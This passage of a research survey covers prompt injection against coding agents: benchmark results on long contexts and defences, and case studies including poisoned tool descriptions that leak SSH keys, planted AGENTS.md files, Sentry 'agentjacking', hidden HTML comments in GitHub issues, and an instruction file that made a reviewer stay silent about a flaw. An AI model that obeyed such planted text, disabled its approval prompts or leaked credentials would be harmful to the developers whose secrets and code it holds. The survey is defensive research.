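With no defence, the attack already succeeded 92 per cent of the time on abstracts, so extra length could add little. MetaSecAlign stopped every attack in an abstract but few in a full paper. SecInfer failed at every length, so its poor result in the main comparison must have a cause other than length, such as the task or the stronger attack.

The bottom row repeats the averages over all four tasks, although the experiment covered only paper review. For paper review alone, Liu and colleagues report 56 per cent for PromptLocate and 100 per cent for MetaSecAlign. Attack success rises steeply with either set of figures, but the exact size of the rise is uncertain.

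The position of the planted text also mattered, most of all in code review. The attack there succeeded 53 per cent of the time when the text was on the first line of the code, 85 per cent in the middle and 87 per cent on the last line. In email summaries the rate rose from 62 per cent at the start to 70 per cent at the end, but that difference is within the margin of error for 100 documents. In CV screening it was 100 per cent at every position. The code review result is a little worrying for coding agents, because the newest tool output normally comes near the end of the context and the developer's rules at the beginning. But the experiment moved text within a single document, and an agent's context also has role labels and many separate messages.

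### Detectors on long documents

LongPIBench also tested nine detectors, programs that flag suspicious text before a model acts on it. Most either flagged nearly every document or missed nearly every attack. In code review, a detector based on the DeBERTa language model missed every attack, while one based on DistilBERT flagged every document, harmless or not. Meta's Prompt Guard raised no false alarms but missed 37 per cent of attacks. Its successor, Prompt Guard 2, missed only 5 per cent but wrongly flagged 73 per cent of harmless documents. PIShield, which reads a model's internal signals, did best, with no false alarms and 13 per cent of attacks missed, but it missed 85 per cent in email summaries. Results on the real documents were similar.

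An obvious fix is to split a document into segments and check each one separately. The researchers tried this and found that short segments exposed more attacks but greatly increased false alarms. Part of the increase arises because one false alarm is enough to flag the whole document. If a detector wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean segments and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag 64 per cent of clean documents with 20 segments. A coding agent that reads hundreds of files in a session would have the same problem.

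### What LongPIBench leaves uncertain

Most of the models tested have between 3 and 8 billion parameters and are far weaker than those in current coding agents. Even against the newer GPT-5.6, authority spoofing succeeded 61 per cent of the time with no added defence, compared with 8 per cent favourable decisions without an attack. The tests of MetaSecAlign cover only its 8B version, and Liu and colleagues warn against applying the results to the 70B version. With the GPT models, they placed the untrusted document under the user label, which models learn to obey, so the results may exaggerate the danger from text that arrives as tool output.

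The documents are also static. Each model received one in a single call and gave an opinion, without running tools or reading further files. The benchmark therefore does not test whether a hostile sentence in an agent's context takes effect many steps later or loses influence as the agent works. The researchers suggest two possible reasons why length weakens a defence, but leave it to later work to tell them apart. A larger input may dilute the signal the defence depends on, or the relative positions of trusted and planted text may change their influence.

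### The same questions in short and long contexts

Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *MINE*. They took 694 questions, each with a short passage that contained the answer, and had a model expand each passage to about 4,000 words on the same topic, leaving the sentence with the answer unchanged. They then planted five kinds of attack in both versions. The table shows average attack success, with the short version first.

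| Defence | Llama 3.2 3B (%) | Llama 3.1 70B (%) | Qwen3 30B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 → 87 | 70 → 76 | 76 → 73 |
| Reminder to ignore instructions in the text | 90 → 85 | 43 → 81 | 71 → 71 |
| Warning about malicious content | 86 → 87 | 51 → 80 | 65 → 59 |
| Repeating the question after the text | 62 → 52 | 29 → 25 | 33 → 28 |
| MINE | 0.5 → 1.6 | 0.6 → 0.4 | 0.5 → 0.7 |

Without a defence, context length made little difference to any of the three models. It did matter for the two warnings on Llama 3.1 70B, which gave fair protection in short contexts and none in long ones. Phan and colleagues attribute this to dilution of the warning in the longer text. If so, dilution does not happen on every model. On Qwen3, the warning about malicious content improved protection by 12 percentage points in short contexts and 14 in long ones. On the smallest model, neither warning had a useful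 effect even in short contexts, so there was no protection for longer contexts to remove.

Repeating the question after the text worked slightly better in long contexts than in short ones on all three models. Perhaps a trusted instruction keeps its influence when it is close to the point where the model starts to answer. That would agree with the position effect in LongPIBench, and it would mean that a security rule near the start of a long system prompt might lose influence. However, the repeated question was a task and not a warning, so the comparison can't separate the effect of position from that of content.

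MINE, the researchers' own defence, removes irrelevant text before the model reads it. It splits the context into short passages, converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for the set of passages *C* that maximises

MI(*q*, *C*) − α · Var(*C*)

where MI measures how closely the set as a whole relates to the user's question *q*, and Var how widely the passages differ from each other. The weight α was 0.4. A planted request usually has nothing to do with the question and little in common with the text around it, so it counts against the set on both terms and drops out without any need to recognise it as an attack. On clean passages the method cost Llama 3.1 70B almost no accuracy.

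Phan and colleagues then designed an adaptive attack that uses knowledge of MINE and its settings. It surrounds the injected request with material on the document's topic and places it at both ends of the document. The attack's success rate against MINE on Llama 3.1 70B rose to 4.8 per cent in short contexts and 23.2 per cent in long ones. Against the defence of repeating the question, it succeeded 16 per cent of the time in short contexts and 40 per cent in long ones. MINE's settings may partly explain why it did worse in long contexts, since it kept 5 passages from a short text and 40 from a long one, which gives a disguised passage a better chance of being kept.

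MINE would need changes before it could protect a coding agent. Its splitter expects ordinary prose, and the researchers acknowledge that it can divide code or structured data too coarsely to separate a planted line from legitimate content. They did adapt MINE to structured tool output and tested it on InjecAgent, where 0.1 per cent of attacks succeeded on Qwen3 and 2.1 per cent on Llama 3.1 70B. But a bug fix often depends on a line that looks irrelevant to the user's request, and neither experiment shows how often MINE would delete such a line.

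### The missing test of the system prompt

In both LongPIBench and MINE, the researchers lengthened the untrusted text. None of the studies here lengthened the trusted system prompt and measured whether injections then succeeded more often. The claim that a long system prompt is in itself a security weakness therefore rests on indirect evidence. Some defences weaken as harmless text accumulates, and earlier studies cited by Chakrabarti and by Paixão and colleagues found that models follow instructions less reliably as the number of instructions grows.

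A long system prompt could have the opposite effect from the one that evidence suggests, because the developer's own instructions may affect the model differently from text on a web page. A 20,000-token system prompt might make the model more likely to overlook a security rule. But it might also contain more such rules, or give the model a clearer idea of its job and so make an injected request stand out.

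A direct test would be fairly simple. An experimenter would keep the model, task, tool output and attack the same, while adding harmless vendor text to the system prompt in stages and varying where the security rules appear. The 1,886 captured requests would supply realistic material. Paixão and colleagues propose using them in controlled experiments that measure correctness, tool use, speed and cost, but not attack success.

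## Which attacks on coding agents have been shown on developers' machines?

Benchmarks measure how a model responds to hostile text. The success of an attack on a real product also depends on what the harness lets the agent do, and many developers run agents on their own computers, under their own accounts. Security researchers have attacked these agents through instruction files, tool descriptions, repository setup steps and outside services that the developer has connected. Most of the attacks were demonstrations, but at least one came from a real attacker.

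### Instruction files

Developers who use the code editor Cursor often copy its instruction files, called rules, from public collections. *Your AI, My Shell* (2025) tested what happens when one of these files contains hostile instructions. The researchers prepared 314 attacks covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that real intruders use. They ran the attacks on Cursor and on GitHub Copilot, an assistant that works inside the editor Visual Studio Code.

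Both products could run commands in the developer's terminal, and up to 84 per cent of attacks succeeded. The attackers' goals included stealing credentials and gaining higher privileges on the machine. Attacks worked against both products with every model, programming language and kind of task tested. The 84 per cent figure is the highest rate reported and dates from September 2025, so it is a poor guide to how often today's models would follow injected instructions.

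Limiting the agent's use of the terminal would not have stopped every attack. The researchers found that a hostile rule file could instead lead the agent to write the malicious command into the project's code. The command could then run without a language model when the developer or a colleague starts the program.

A real attacker has since tried to use an instruction file. On 22 October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described an AGENTS.md file the company had found in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. The file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, but it directed the agent to install a known malicious package from npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages. According to *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026), Forever stopped the agent before any code ran but could not determine how the file had got there. The package is no longer on npm.

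Forever also showed that a web page can save a file to the Downloads folder when someone merely visits it. The customer's file may have arrived this way. The full title of the company's report states as fact that attackers are planting these files from the web, but the evidence from that machine doesn't establish this.

In Forever's tests, similar files hijacked Codex and Claude Code. Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90 per cent of attempts, according to the news report *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code*. About half of Forever's customers had started a coding agent in the Downloads folder, and Claude Code alone had run more than 1,300 sessions there on their machines.

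Forever, which sells protection for agents, argues that vendors can't simply patch the problem, because the products are designed to read and follow any instruction file in the folder they open. That is true of the general design, but a harness could still ask the user before loading instructions from a folder that isn't a software project. This would at least address attacks through the Downloads folder.

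### Tool descriptions

In its *MCP Security Notification* of 1 April 2025, Invariant Labs gave the name "tool poisoning" to an attack in which the operator of an MCP server hides instructions in a tool's description. It listed Anthropic, OpenAI and the automation company Zapier among the affected providers, and Cursor among the affected clients.

In a demonstration on Cursor, the description of a poisoned tool for adding two numbers led the agent to read the user's private SSH key, which can give access to other computers, and send it to the operator of the server that provided the tool. The agent could do this because it had permission to read the user's files. The user was unlikely to notice because the interface shows a simplified description, while the model receives the full one. An operator can also change a description after the user has approved the tool, so checking it once at installation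 isn't enough.

A poisoned tool description takes effect while the model is still deciding what to do. The poisoned tool may never run, because its description can direct the agent to misuse a different, legitimate tool. *MCPTox* (2025) tested this on 45 real MCP servers, whereas most earlier benchmarks planted their attacks in the output of simulated tools. OpenAI's o1-mini was the most vulnerable of the 20 models tested, with attacks succeeding 72.8 per cent of the time. Every model refused fewer than 3 per cent of the attacks, so open refusal was seldom the reason an attack failed. All of these models are now old.

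The researchers also moved attacks written for tool output into tool descriptions, where the attacks succeeded much less often. An attacker evidently has to write differently for each channel. An agent's resistance to hostile tool output is therefore weak evidence that it will resist hostile tool descriptions, so a vendor would need to test both.

### Repository setup and review

On 25 June 2026, researchers at 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding flaws in AI systems, demonstrated an attack on Claude Code that starts with a common request from developers, to download an unfamiliar project and get it running. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) describes how routine setup steps led the agent to fetch and run a program from outside the repository. The program opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the developer's machine.

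The repository itself contained no malicious code, so a scanner or a human reviewer would have found almost nothing wrong with it. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding agents can be tricked into installing malware* counts three innocent-looking levels of indirection between the agent's first step and the harmful program. The agent ran with the developer's permissions, so the attacker would have gained the developer's secrets, code and access keys. ThreatCluster, a security news summary service, recorded no use of the method by real attackers.

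This case is hard to attribute to role confusion. The user had asked the agent to set up the project, and following the project's setup instructions is a reasonable way to do that. A hurried human developer could have done the same. 0DIN's researchers recommend treating automated setup as untrusted code and requiring a person to approve it. Requiring approval goes against the trend towards fewer approval prompts.

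A demonstration in July 2026 showed what can happen without that approval. The AI Now Institute, which studies AI policy, called it Friendly Fire. According to iMasters' *Claude Code executa binário malicioso quando você pede uma revisão* (2026), a Brazilian news report, the user asked Claude Code to review a third-party library. In its automatic mode, the agent found an attacker's program in the repository and ran it on the user's machine.

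The same version of the attack worked on four models, so an attacker might not need to know which one the victim used. Friendly Fire is in one respect more troubling than the 0DIN case, because a developer may request a review to decide whether code is safe to run, whereas setting up a project nearly always involves running some of its code.

### Connected services

Many agents can also read from services that a development team uses every day, such as Sentry, which collects error reports from running software. A developer who connects Sentry to a coding agent can ask the agent to find and fix the latest errors.

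Programs send error reports to Sentry with a credential that is often public, because websites must include it in code that every visitor's browser downloads. An outsider can therefore submit a false report. In June 2026, Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* showed that such a report can lead an agent to run an attacker's code on the developer's machine, an attack Tenet called "agentjacking". The planted text looks just like Sentry's own advice on fixing errors, as Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* explains, so the agent has little reason to treat it differently.

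Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that the attack worked on Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, on Windows and macOS and in automated cloud pipelines. The reported success rate was 85 per cent. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that agents ran the code even when they were told to ignore such text. Firewalls and the monitoring software on developers' machines missed the attack, probably because the commands came from the developer's own account.

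Tenet Security also found 2,388 exposed organisations outside its laboratory, each with a usable public credential, and saw more than 100 agents act on the false reports. The agents ran Tenet's own harmless test package, so the exercise caused no known damage, but it is good evidence that the attack works in real development environments.

An exposed credential lets an outsider submit a false error report to Sentry, but the report has an effect only if someone at the organisation has connected an agent to Sentry and asks it to deal with the error. The number of agents that acted is roughly 4 per cent of the number of exposed organisations, but this isn't a success rate, because it depends on how many organisations Tenet sent reports to and how many of those used such an agent.

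Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix its root cause, calling it "technically not defensible" at the platform level. The refusal is understandable because Sentry has to accept error messages from software running on strangers' computers, and those messages can contain almost any text. A filter at Sentry would have to distinguish hostile suggestions from helpful ones, which the agent also fails to do. The agent's harness can better limit the damage because it controls whether a command runs.

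The second case is a flaw in Microsoft's official MCP server for Azure DevOps, the company's service for storing code and managing software projects. Manifold Security disclosed it on 21 July 2026. An attacker could hide text in the description of a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code. The text was invisible in a browser but reached any agent that read the description. According to *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026), the agent could then retrieve sensitive information using the developer's own permissions.

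In Manifold's proof of concept, the agent leaked data from other projects that it had no reason to open for the review, and it did not need to run any code to do so. The case closely resembles Hardy's compiler because the developer was allowed to read those projects and the attacker was not. Many Azure DevOps projects are private, so the most likely attacker is perhaps someone who can propose changes to one project and wants to see another.

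*Invisible Ink* (2026) describes the flaw as a gap in an existing Microsoft protection. If so, Microsoft can close this gap by extending the protection. Making the hidden text visible would also help human reviewers, but only if they read the whole description before the agent does. Public issues and pull requests are a bigger problem for agents that run on GitHub itself and start work without a developer present.

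### The same weakness across products

Two large sets of disclosures from 2025 suggest that these cases reflect a problem shared by many vendors rather than a series of separate mistakes. In August of that year, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a flaw in an AI product almost every day, in a series called the Month of AI Bugs. The products included GitHub Copilot, Claude Code, Cursor, Amazon Q Developer, Google's Jules and Cognition's Devin.

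Rehberger's attacks often combined planted text with a permission that the vendor had considered harmless. Copilot could edit project files, including its own settings, without asking. Planted text could lead it to turn off its approval prompts, which let it run any command. Microsoft fixed this in August 2025. Claude Code could run certain network commands without approval, and an attacker could use them to send out the contents of private files. Anthropic fixed this before Rehberger published it. Cognition acknowledged Rehberger's report on Devin in April, but more than 120 days later Rehberger knew of no fix.

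In December 2025, the researcher Ari Marzouk published the other set of disclosures under the name IDEsaster, after the integrated development environments (IDEs) in which programmers write code. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Marzouk had found more than 30 vulnerabilities over six months, in products including Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline. Twenty-four of the vulnerabilities received CVE identifiers, the standard reference numbers for publicly known security flaws.

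IDEsaster attacks combine prompt injection with legitimate features of the editor. Many of these features were safe enough when only the programmer could operate them, but an agent that can change files or settings may also trigger them for an attacker. Marzouk was most surprised that "multiple universal attack chains affected each and every AI IDE tested". An attack that works on every product probably exploits something in their shared design, since so many teams are unlikely to have made the same programming error independently.

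Neither set of disclosures shows how often real attackers use these flaws. Fixing one of them doesn't make the model better at recognising planted text, but it is still worthwhile because it limits what an attacker can do with a hijacked agent. Microsoft's fix, for example, stopped Copilot from changing its own approval settings.

### Attacks that need no injected text

Some recent attacks on coding agents resemble prompt injection but work without influencing the model. Digital Matters' *GitSpawn* (2026) describes one that Manifold Security disclosed on 1 September 2026. When a session starts, Claude Code and six other agents run git to gather facts about the repository. A hostile git configuration could make these git commands run the attacker's chosen program. The program ran before the model had received any input and before any sandbox check or approval prompt. Cloning a repository normally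 is safe, but a zip file or shared folder can carry the hostile configuration.

Plugin4Shell is a flaw in how agents install plugins, the add-ons that give them new abilities. Marketplaces protect users by "pinning" each plugin. Someone reviews one exact version, and the marketplace records its fingerprint so that agents install only that version. On 17 September 2026, AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell* revealed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned version but never checked that they had received it. An attacker who controlled a plugin's repository could substitute other code, which then ran with the user's permissions. If automatic updates were on, the user did not have to click anything.

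*Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026) reports that Claude Code is safe in version 2.1.179 and later, and Codex in version 0.146.0 and later. As of 21 September, Copilot had no fix, and Gemini CLI will not get one because Google has discontinued it.

Training a model to resist hostile instructions would not have stopped GitSpawn or Plugin4Shell, because no model made the harmful decision. Both can be fixed completely. For example, an agent can compare a plugin's fingerprint with the expected one and refuse to install the plugin if they differ. Prompt injection has no complete fix, because there is no comparable test for whether a sentence in a README is hostile.

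AIR Security's own earlier work casts doubt on its claim that Plugin4Shell is the first supply-chain vulnerability in AI agents, meaning one in the distribution of add-ons rather than in the agent or the model. AIR had already reported that outsiders could take over the repositories behind 925 skills used by 134,000 agents. Skills are packaged instructions that an agent loads for particular kinds of task. In another experiment, AIR published a malicious skill and, by its count, gained control of more than 26,000 agents. AIR sells a marketplace and a filter for add-ons, so it benefits from publicity about these dangers, but two vendors changed their products in response to Plugin4Shell.

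### What the injection cases have in common

In every case of injection, the agent used access that the developer had given it for legitimate work. Developers want agents to install packages, run setup scripts and read other projects, so a vendor can't simply remove these abilities.

The planted AGENTS.md file is the only one of these cases known to involve a real attacker, and that attack failed. This is only mildly reassuring, because successful attacks could be hard to detect, as Tenet's tests suggest. Most of those who found these attacks also sell security products, so they have a reason to publicise alarming cases. Their demonstrations show that the attacks are possible, but not how common they are.

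| Case | Where the text was | Access the agent used | Effect | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Your AI, My Shell* | Rule file | Terminal, code editing | Up to 84% of attacks succeeded | Laboratory |
| Forever Security | AGENTS.md in Downloads | Package installation | Blocked before any code ran | Real attack |
| Invariant Labs | Tool description | The user's files | Private key leaked | Demonstration |
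| 0DIN | Repository setup steps | Terminal | Remote control of the machine | Demonstration |
| AI Now Institute | Library under review | Running programs without approval | Attacker's program ran | Demonstration |
| Tenet Security | Error report in Sentry | Terminal, package installation | More than 100 outside agents ran test code | Laboratory and field test |
| Manifold Security | Pull request in Azure DevOps | The developer's access to other projects | Data leaked | Demonstration |

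## How are agents that handle GitHub issues and pull requests attacked, and how often?

Many GitHub projects run coding agents that start automatically when someone opens an issue (a public bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code). GitHub Actions, the site's automation service, can launch a job in which an agent reads the new text and may then label the issue, review the change or try to fix the bug. Anyone with a GitHub account can write to such an agent, and in many projects posting the text is enough to start it. By contrast, a developer who runs an agent on a laptop decides when it starts and roughly what it reads.

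These agents also hold credentials. A job on GitHub Actions normally receives a token for the repository, which may let it post comments, change labels or alter code. It often also receives a key for the language model's paid service. Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". An agent on a public project can easily have all three, because it can send data out by posting a public comment.

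Developers commonly run coding agents through GitHub workflow files, which define automated jobs. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) counted about 30,300 workflow files that referred to Anthropic's ready-made job for Claude Code, 2,200 that referred to OpenAI's for Codex and 1,600 that referred to Google's for Gemini CLI. The counts, from September 2026, include jobs that outsiders cannot trigger.

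### Private repositories leaked through a public issue

An early demonstration still needed a developer to start the agent. In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), a user had used GitHub's official MCP server to connect Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application, to a GitHub account with one public repository and several private ones. A stranger posted an issue with planted instructions in the public repository, and the user asked the agent to look at the open issues.

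The agent, running Claude Opus 4, read the planted issue, collected information from the private repositories and put it in a pull request on the public one, where anyone could read it. The leaked details included the name of a private project, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. The repositories were set up for the demonstration. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant observes that many people choose to allow every call and stop watching.

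The server and its tools worked as designed, so Invariant concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server. Invariant recommended a rule in the surrounding software that limits an agent to one repository per session. This rule would have stopped the leak, because the agent had to read from one repository and write to another. It would also block legitimate work that spans several repositories. Invariant sells a product that enforces such rules.

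GitHub did change the server, though. In August, GitHub (2025) announced that it would block tool calls that would expose credentials in public repositories. A credential filter would probably not catch a sentence about someone's salary. In December, GitHub (2025) turned on sanitisation of incoming content by default and added an optional "lockdown mode". According to GitHub's documentation, this mode shows the agent only items in public repositories whose authors have permission to change the code. It would have hidden the stranger's issue, but it would also hide all legitimate bug reports from users without that permission.

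Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48529* describes a flaw in lockdown mode where the server could reuse one user's stored access information for another, which might let an outsider's text through.

### Comment and Control

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, published attacks on three vendors' agents under the name "Comment and Control". The table is based on SecurityWeek's article *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

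| Target | Where the text was | Effect | Vendor's response | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Pull request title | The agent ran commands and revealed credentials in its findings or the job's log | Rated it critical and blocked one tool | $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action | Issue title and comments | The attacker obtained a full API key | Added warnings to the system prompt | $1,337 |
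| GitHub Copilot Agent | HTML comment in an issue | The agent searched for secrets and got past the network firewall | Called it a known architectural limitation | $500 |

The attacks on Claude Code and Gemini CLI began as soon as the attacker posted the text. Copilot started only when someone at the project assigned the issue to it. That person would have seen a harmless-looking issue, because the instructions were in an HTML comment, which GitHub doesn't display. In all three cases the stolen credentials left through GitHub itself, which a firewall can hardly block when the agent's job is to post there.

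Guan considers the fixes partial. Google's warnings leave the Gemini agent with the same tools as before. Anthropic blocked one command instead of restricting the reviewer to the few tools it needs, so Guan expects the attack to work again with different text, although he did not attempt a full bypass. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that no vendor published a security advisory or requested a CVE identifier. Projects still running an older version might therefore never have learned of the danger.

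### GitInject: testing real workflows

Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject to test such attacks in temporary GitHub repositories. For each test, it creates a repository, installs a vendor's workflow, submits a hostile contribution and checks what happened to the repository. The researchers tried eleven attacks, five times each, on workflows for Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cline, a coding agent that can use models from several companies. At least one serious attack succeeded against each vendor's workflow.

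The researchers used the vendors' published configurations, except that for Gemini they changed the trigger so the job could use the repository's secrets when an outsider opened a pull request. A project would need that setting to review outside contributions fully automatically, but it made it possible to steal Google's API key.

The most effective attacks used instruction files. An outsider adds a CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md file to a pull request. The review job checks out the pull request's version of the project, and the harness loads the new file as instructions before the review begins. The agent then takes instructions from the pull request it is reviewing, before a maintainer has accepted any of it.

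In one test, the pull request also contained a security module with a subtle flaw in how it compared secret values. The planted instruction file narrowed the scope of the review to exclude the flaw, and Claude did not report it. When the researchers submitted the same code without the instruction file, Claude reported the flaw. This attack works without a shell or a stolen credential because the attacker benefits when the reviewer fails to mention a flaw.

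Seven of the nine models tested followed both instruction-file attacks, but only three followed any instructions in the text of a pull request or issue. The researchers tested the same two payloads through both channels on the seven vulnerable models. In ten of the fourteen comparisons, the payload worked in the instruction file but not in the pull request's text. This is good evidence that the authority a harness gives to a text can matter as much as the wording. Anthropic's workflow, for example, tells the model to "always read and follow" CLAUDE.md.

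Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both instruction-file attacks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro followed both. All nine models tested now have successors. With only five runs, an attack that failed every time could still have a true success rate of up to 43 per cent. Guan's successful attack through a pull request title shows that text from an outsider can still work on workflows this test did not cover.

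Instruction-file attacks on Claude Code also succeeded in all five runs on GitLab, a rival to GitHub, and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Token theft through a pull request's text failed on GitHub and GitLab but succeeded in all five runs on Hugging Face. The researchers suspect that Hugging Face's agent gives pull request text the same authority as instruction files, but did not test this.

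Simulated tests missed most of the attacks that worked on GitHub. For 69 combinations of attack, model and task, the researchers compared the live result with results from three established test environments. Fourteen attacks succeeded on GitHub. AgentDojo missed ten of them, and InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all fourteen, because their imitation tools lack the files and credentials found on a real GitHub machine. AgentDojo also predicted success for eight attacks that GitHub's own restrictions had stopped. None of the three was designed for this setting, so the main lesson is that their scores are not a reliable way to judge whether a GitHub workflow is safe.

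GitInject also measured several fixes on nine attacks that arrive by pull request and on five ordinary review tasks.

| Fix | Attacks that still succeeded (of 9) | Ordinary tasks completed (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Do not save the repository token to disk | 6 | 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 | 4 |
| Delete Markdown files before the review | 3 | 4 |
| All three of the above | 2 | 4 |
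| Run only for trusted authors | 0 | 4 |
| All four | 0 | 3 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 | 4 |

The token fix is a one-line change with no downside. Running the agent only for trusted authors stops all nine attacks, but the agent then ignores everyone else, which defeats much of its purpose on an open project. An agent that can only advise cannot merge bad code itself, but the attacks still corrupt its advice, and a busy maintainer may rely on it.

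One attack still worked after all three basic fixes, but it only wastes the project's money. A very long pull request makes the agent process and produce as much text as possible, and the measured cost was up to $1.11. Restricting the agent's tools doesn't help, because the project pays for the model either way. The researchers reported their findings to GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before releasing the attacks.

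### The Cline compromise

In February 2026 an intruder published an unauthorised version of Cline's software. Cline's maintainers had added a Claude-based agent in December 2025 to sort incoming issues. Any GitHub user could trigger it by opening an issue, and it could run shell commands. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) describes this as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

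The sorting job could read the code but not change it, and it held no credentials for publishing software. But it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that built Cline's nightly releases, which did hold those credentials. An intruder who controlled the sorting agent could plant altered files in the cache to run code in the release job. In *Clinejection* (2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan tested the injection on a copy of the repository, and Claude Opus 4.5 ran the planted command in every attempt.

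Khan reported the flaw on 1 January, tried several more times to reach the company and published it on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong npm token. The next day Khan forwarded an anonymous message from someone who claimed to hold working credentials, and Cline replied that it had revoked them all.

On 17 February someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program, which also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, on the user's machine. Cline replaced the release after about eight hours. StepSecurity reports about 4,000 downloads in that time. The program itself was unchanged, and GitHub's advisory rated the incident as low severity. With the same access, an intruder might have published a hostile version of Cline's editor extension. Snyk's *How “Clinejection”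 Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) puts Cline's users at more than five million.

It isn't certain that the intruder got in by prompt injection. Khan found signs of tampering with the cache in nightly jobs from 31 January to 3 February. Khan calls the sorting agent the most obvious way in, but says the route is unclear. Snyk, which has a security partnership with Cline, states as fact that the intruder exploited the flaw Khan had published. The case is strong evidence that a sorting agent can expose a project's release credentials, but weaker evidence that someone used one to steal them.

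Cline has since removed its AI sorting jobs. It also stopped using caches in jobs that hold publishing credentials and replaced its permanent npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a specific job and version of the code. These last two changes are ordinary release security and would help however an intruder got in.

### Searching 142.7 million items

These cases show what is possible, but not how often anyone tries it. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) looked for actual attempts across GitHub. Nakibly and Babo collected every public issue and pull request created from June to September 2026, about 95 million. They added about 48 million items from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, which extended the search back to August 2025 and covered comments and reviews.

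Searching for suspicious phrases did not work. In a trial on one month of data, a search for 3,721 phrases found 123 candidates, of which 116 were false alarms. Many came from people discussing or testing prompt injection, as programmers often do on GitHub. The researchers therefore looked for concealed text instead, by extracting HTML comments from issues, pull requests and comments. Human readers never see these HTML comments, but agents usually receive them in full.

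Most hidden text, such as reminders to whoever is filling in a form, is harmless. A fast language model screened the text, and a stronger one checked what the first flagged. The researchers then compared what the stronger model kept with each project's templates, the standard forms that GitHub copies into new issues and pull requests. The comparison removed 60 per cent of that text. Without it, they would have attributed thousands of the projects' own notes to the people who filled in the forms.

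| Stage | Items remaining |
|---|---|
| Issues, pull requests and comments scanned | 142,716,078 |
| Contained hidden text after removal of routine markers | 4,902,477 |
| Flagged by the fast model | 34,448 |
| Kept by the stronger model | 13,141 |
| Not made up entirely of template text | 5,251 |
| Confirmed by hand as aimed at AI | 2,281 |

Reviewers checked each of the 5,251 remaining items, including its full text, its repository and sometimes the repository's code. They counted a text as an attack if it tried to make someone else's agent act against that person's interests. The same sentence could therefore be configuration if a project wrote it for its own agent but an attack if an outsider wrote it. They excluded people's tests of their own agents and harmless probes clearly marked as tests.

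The stronger model had labelled 1,019 of these items as attacks, but manual review confirmed only 32. The review also found 11 attacks among items the model had put in a milder category. A second reviewer independently labelled a sample of 243 items, including all the attacks, and the two reviewers resolved their disagreements by discussion.

### What people hide from human readers

| Purpose | Findings | Share (%) | Example |
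|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | 67 | An agent claims a task so that others leave it alone |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | 16 | A team asks its AI reviewer to write in Japanese |
| Restricting or exposing agents | 345 | 15 | A form tells agents not to fill in the part meant for a person |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 | 2 | An issue tells a sorting agent to reveal its credentials |

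The 43 attacks amount to about one in 3.3 million items. A single account posted eleven of them in its own repositories on one day. These required any agent that took on the work to follow the account and give its projects stars, GitHub's mark of approval. Without these eleven, the rate would be about one in 4.5 million.

Nineteen attacks tried to steal credentials, sixteen tried to make an agent do something else for the attacker, and eight tried to forge its verdict, for example by making it pass an issue it should have held back. One attempted theft appeared in the repository of Google's Gemini CLI. It would have looked to a maintainer like an ordinary bug report about a crash, but it contained hidden instructions for the project's agent for finding duplicate issues to copy its access token, in disguised form, to a place where a later step might reveal it.

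Of the 43 attacks, 24 targeted an agent that the project itself ran, usually the one that sorts new issues. Nine named the agent's tools or output fields, so the attacker had probably read the project's workflow files. Nineteen were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic.

Some of the attackers may have been security researchers, so the number of criminals behind the 43 attacks may be small. Six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack has worked, and several targeted companies that pay for reports of flaws. The median account was 2.8 years old when it posted, which doesn't suggest disposable accounts. Nakibly and Babo count the possible research cases as attacks because the services that researchers use can also receive real secrets.

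The researchers also checked the README files of the two million most popular repositories. Maintainers write these files and visitors' agents read them, so an attack there would mean maintainers were targeting their own users. Only four repositories contained an attack, and two of those were renamed copies of the other two. One attack told language models to buy a particular cryptocurrency token. The researchers found no attacks in another 250,000 READMEs from newly created repositories.

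In November, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact, and only one of the targeted projects had removed the attack. Some of the 34 were in issues that maintainers had closed. Closing an issue doesn't delete its text, so an agent that searches old issues can still read it.

### Growth, and markers that anyone can forge

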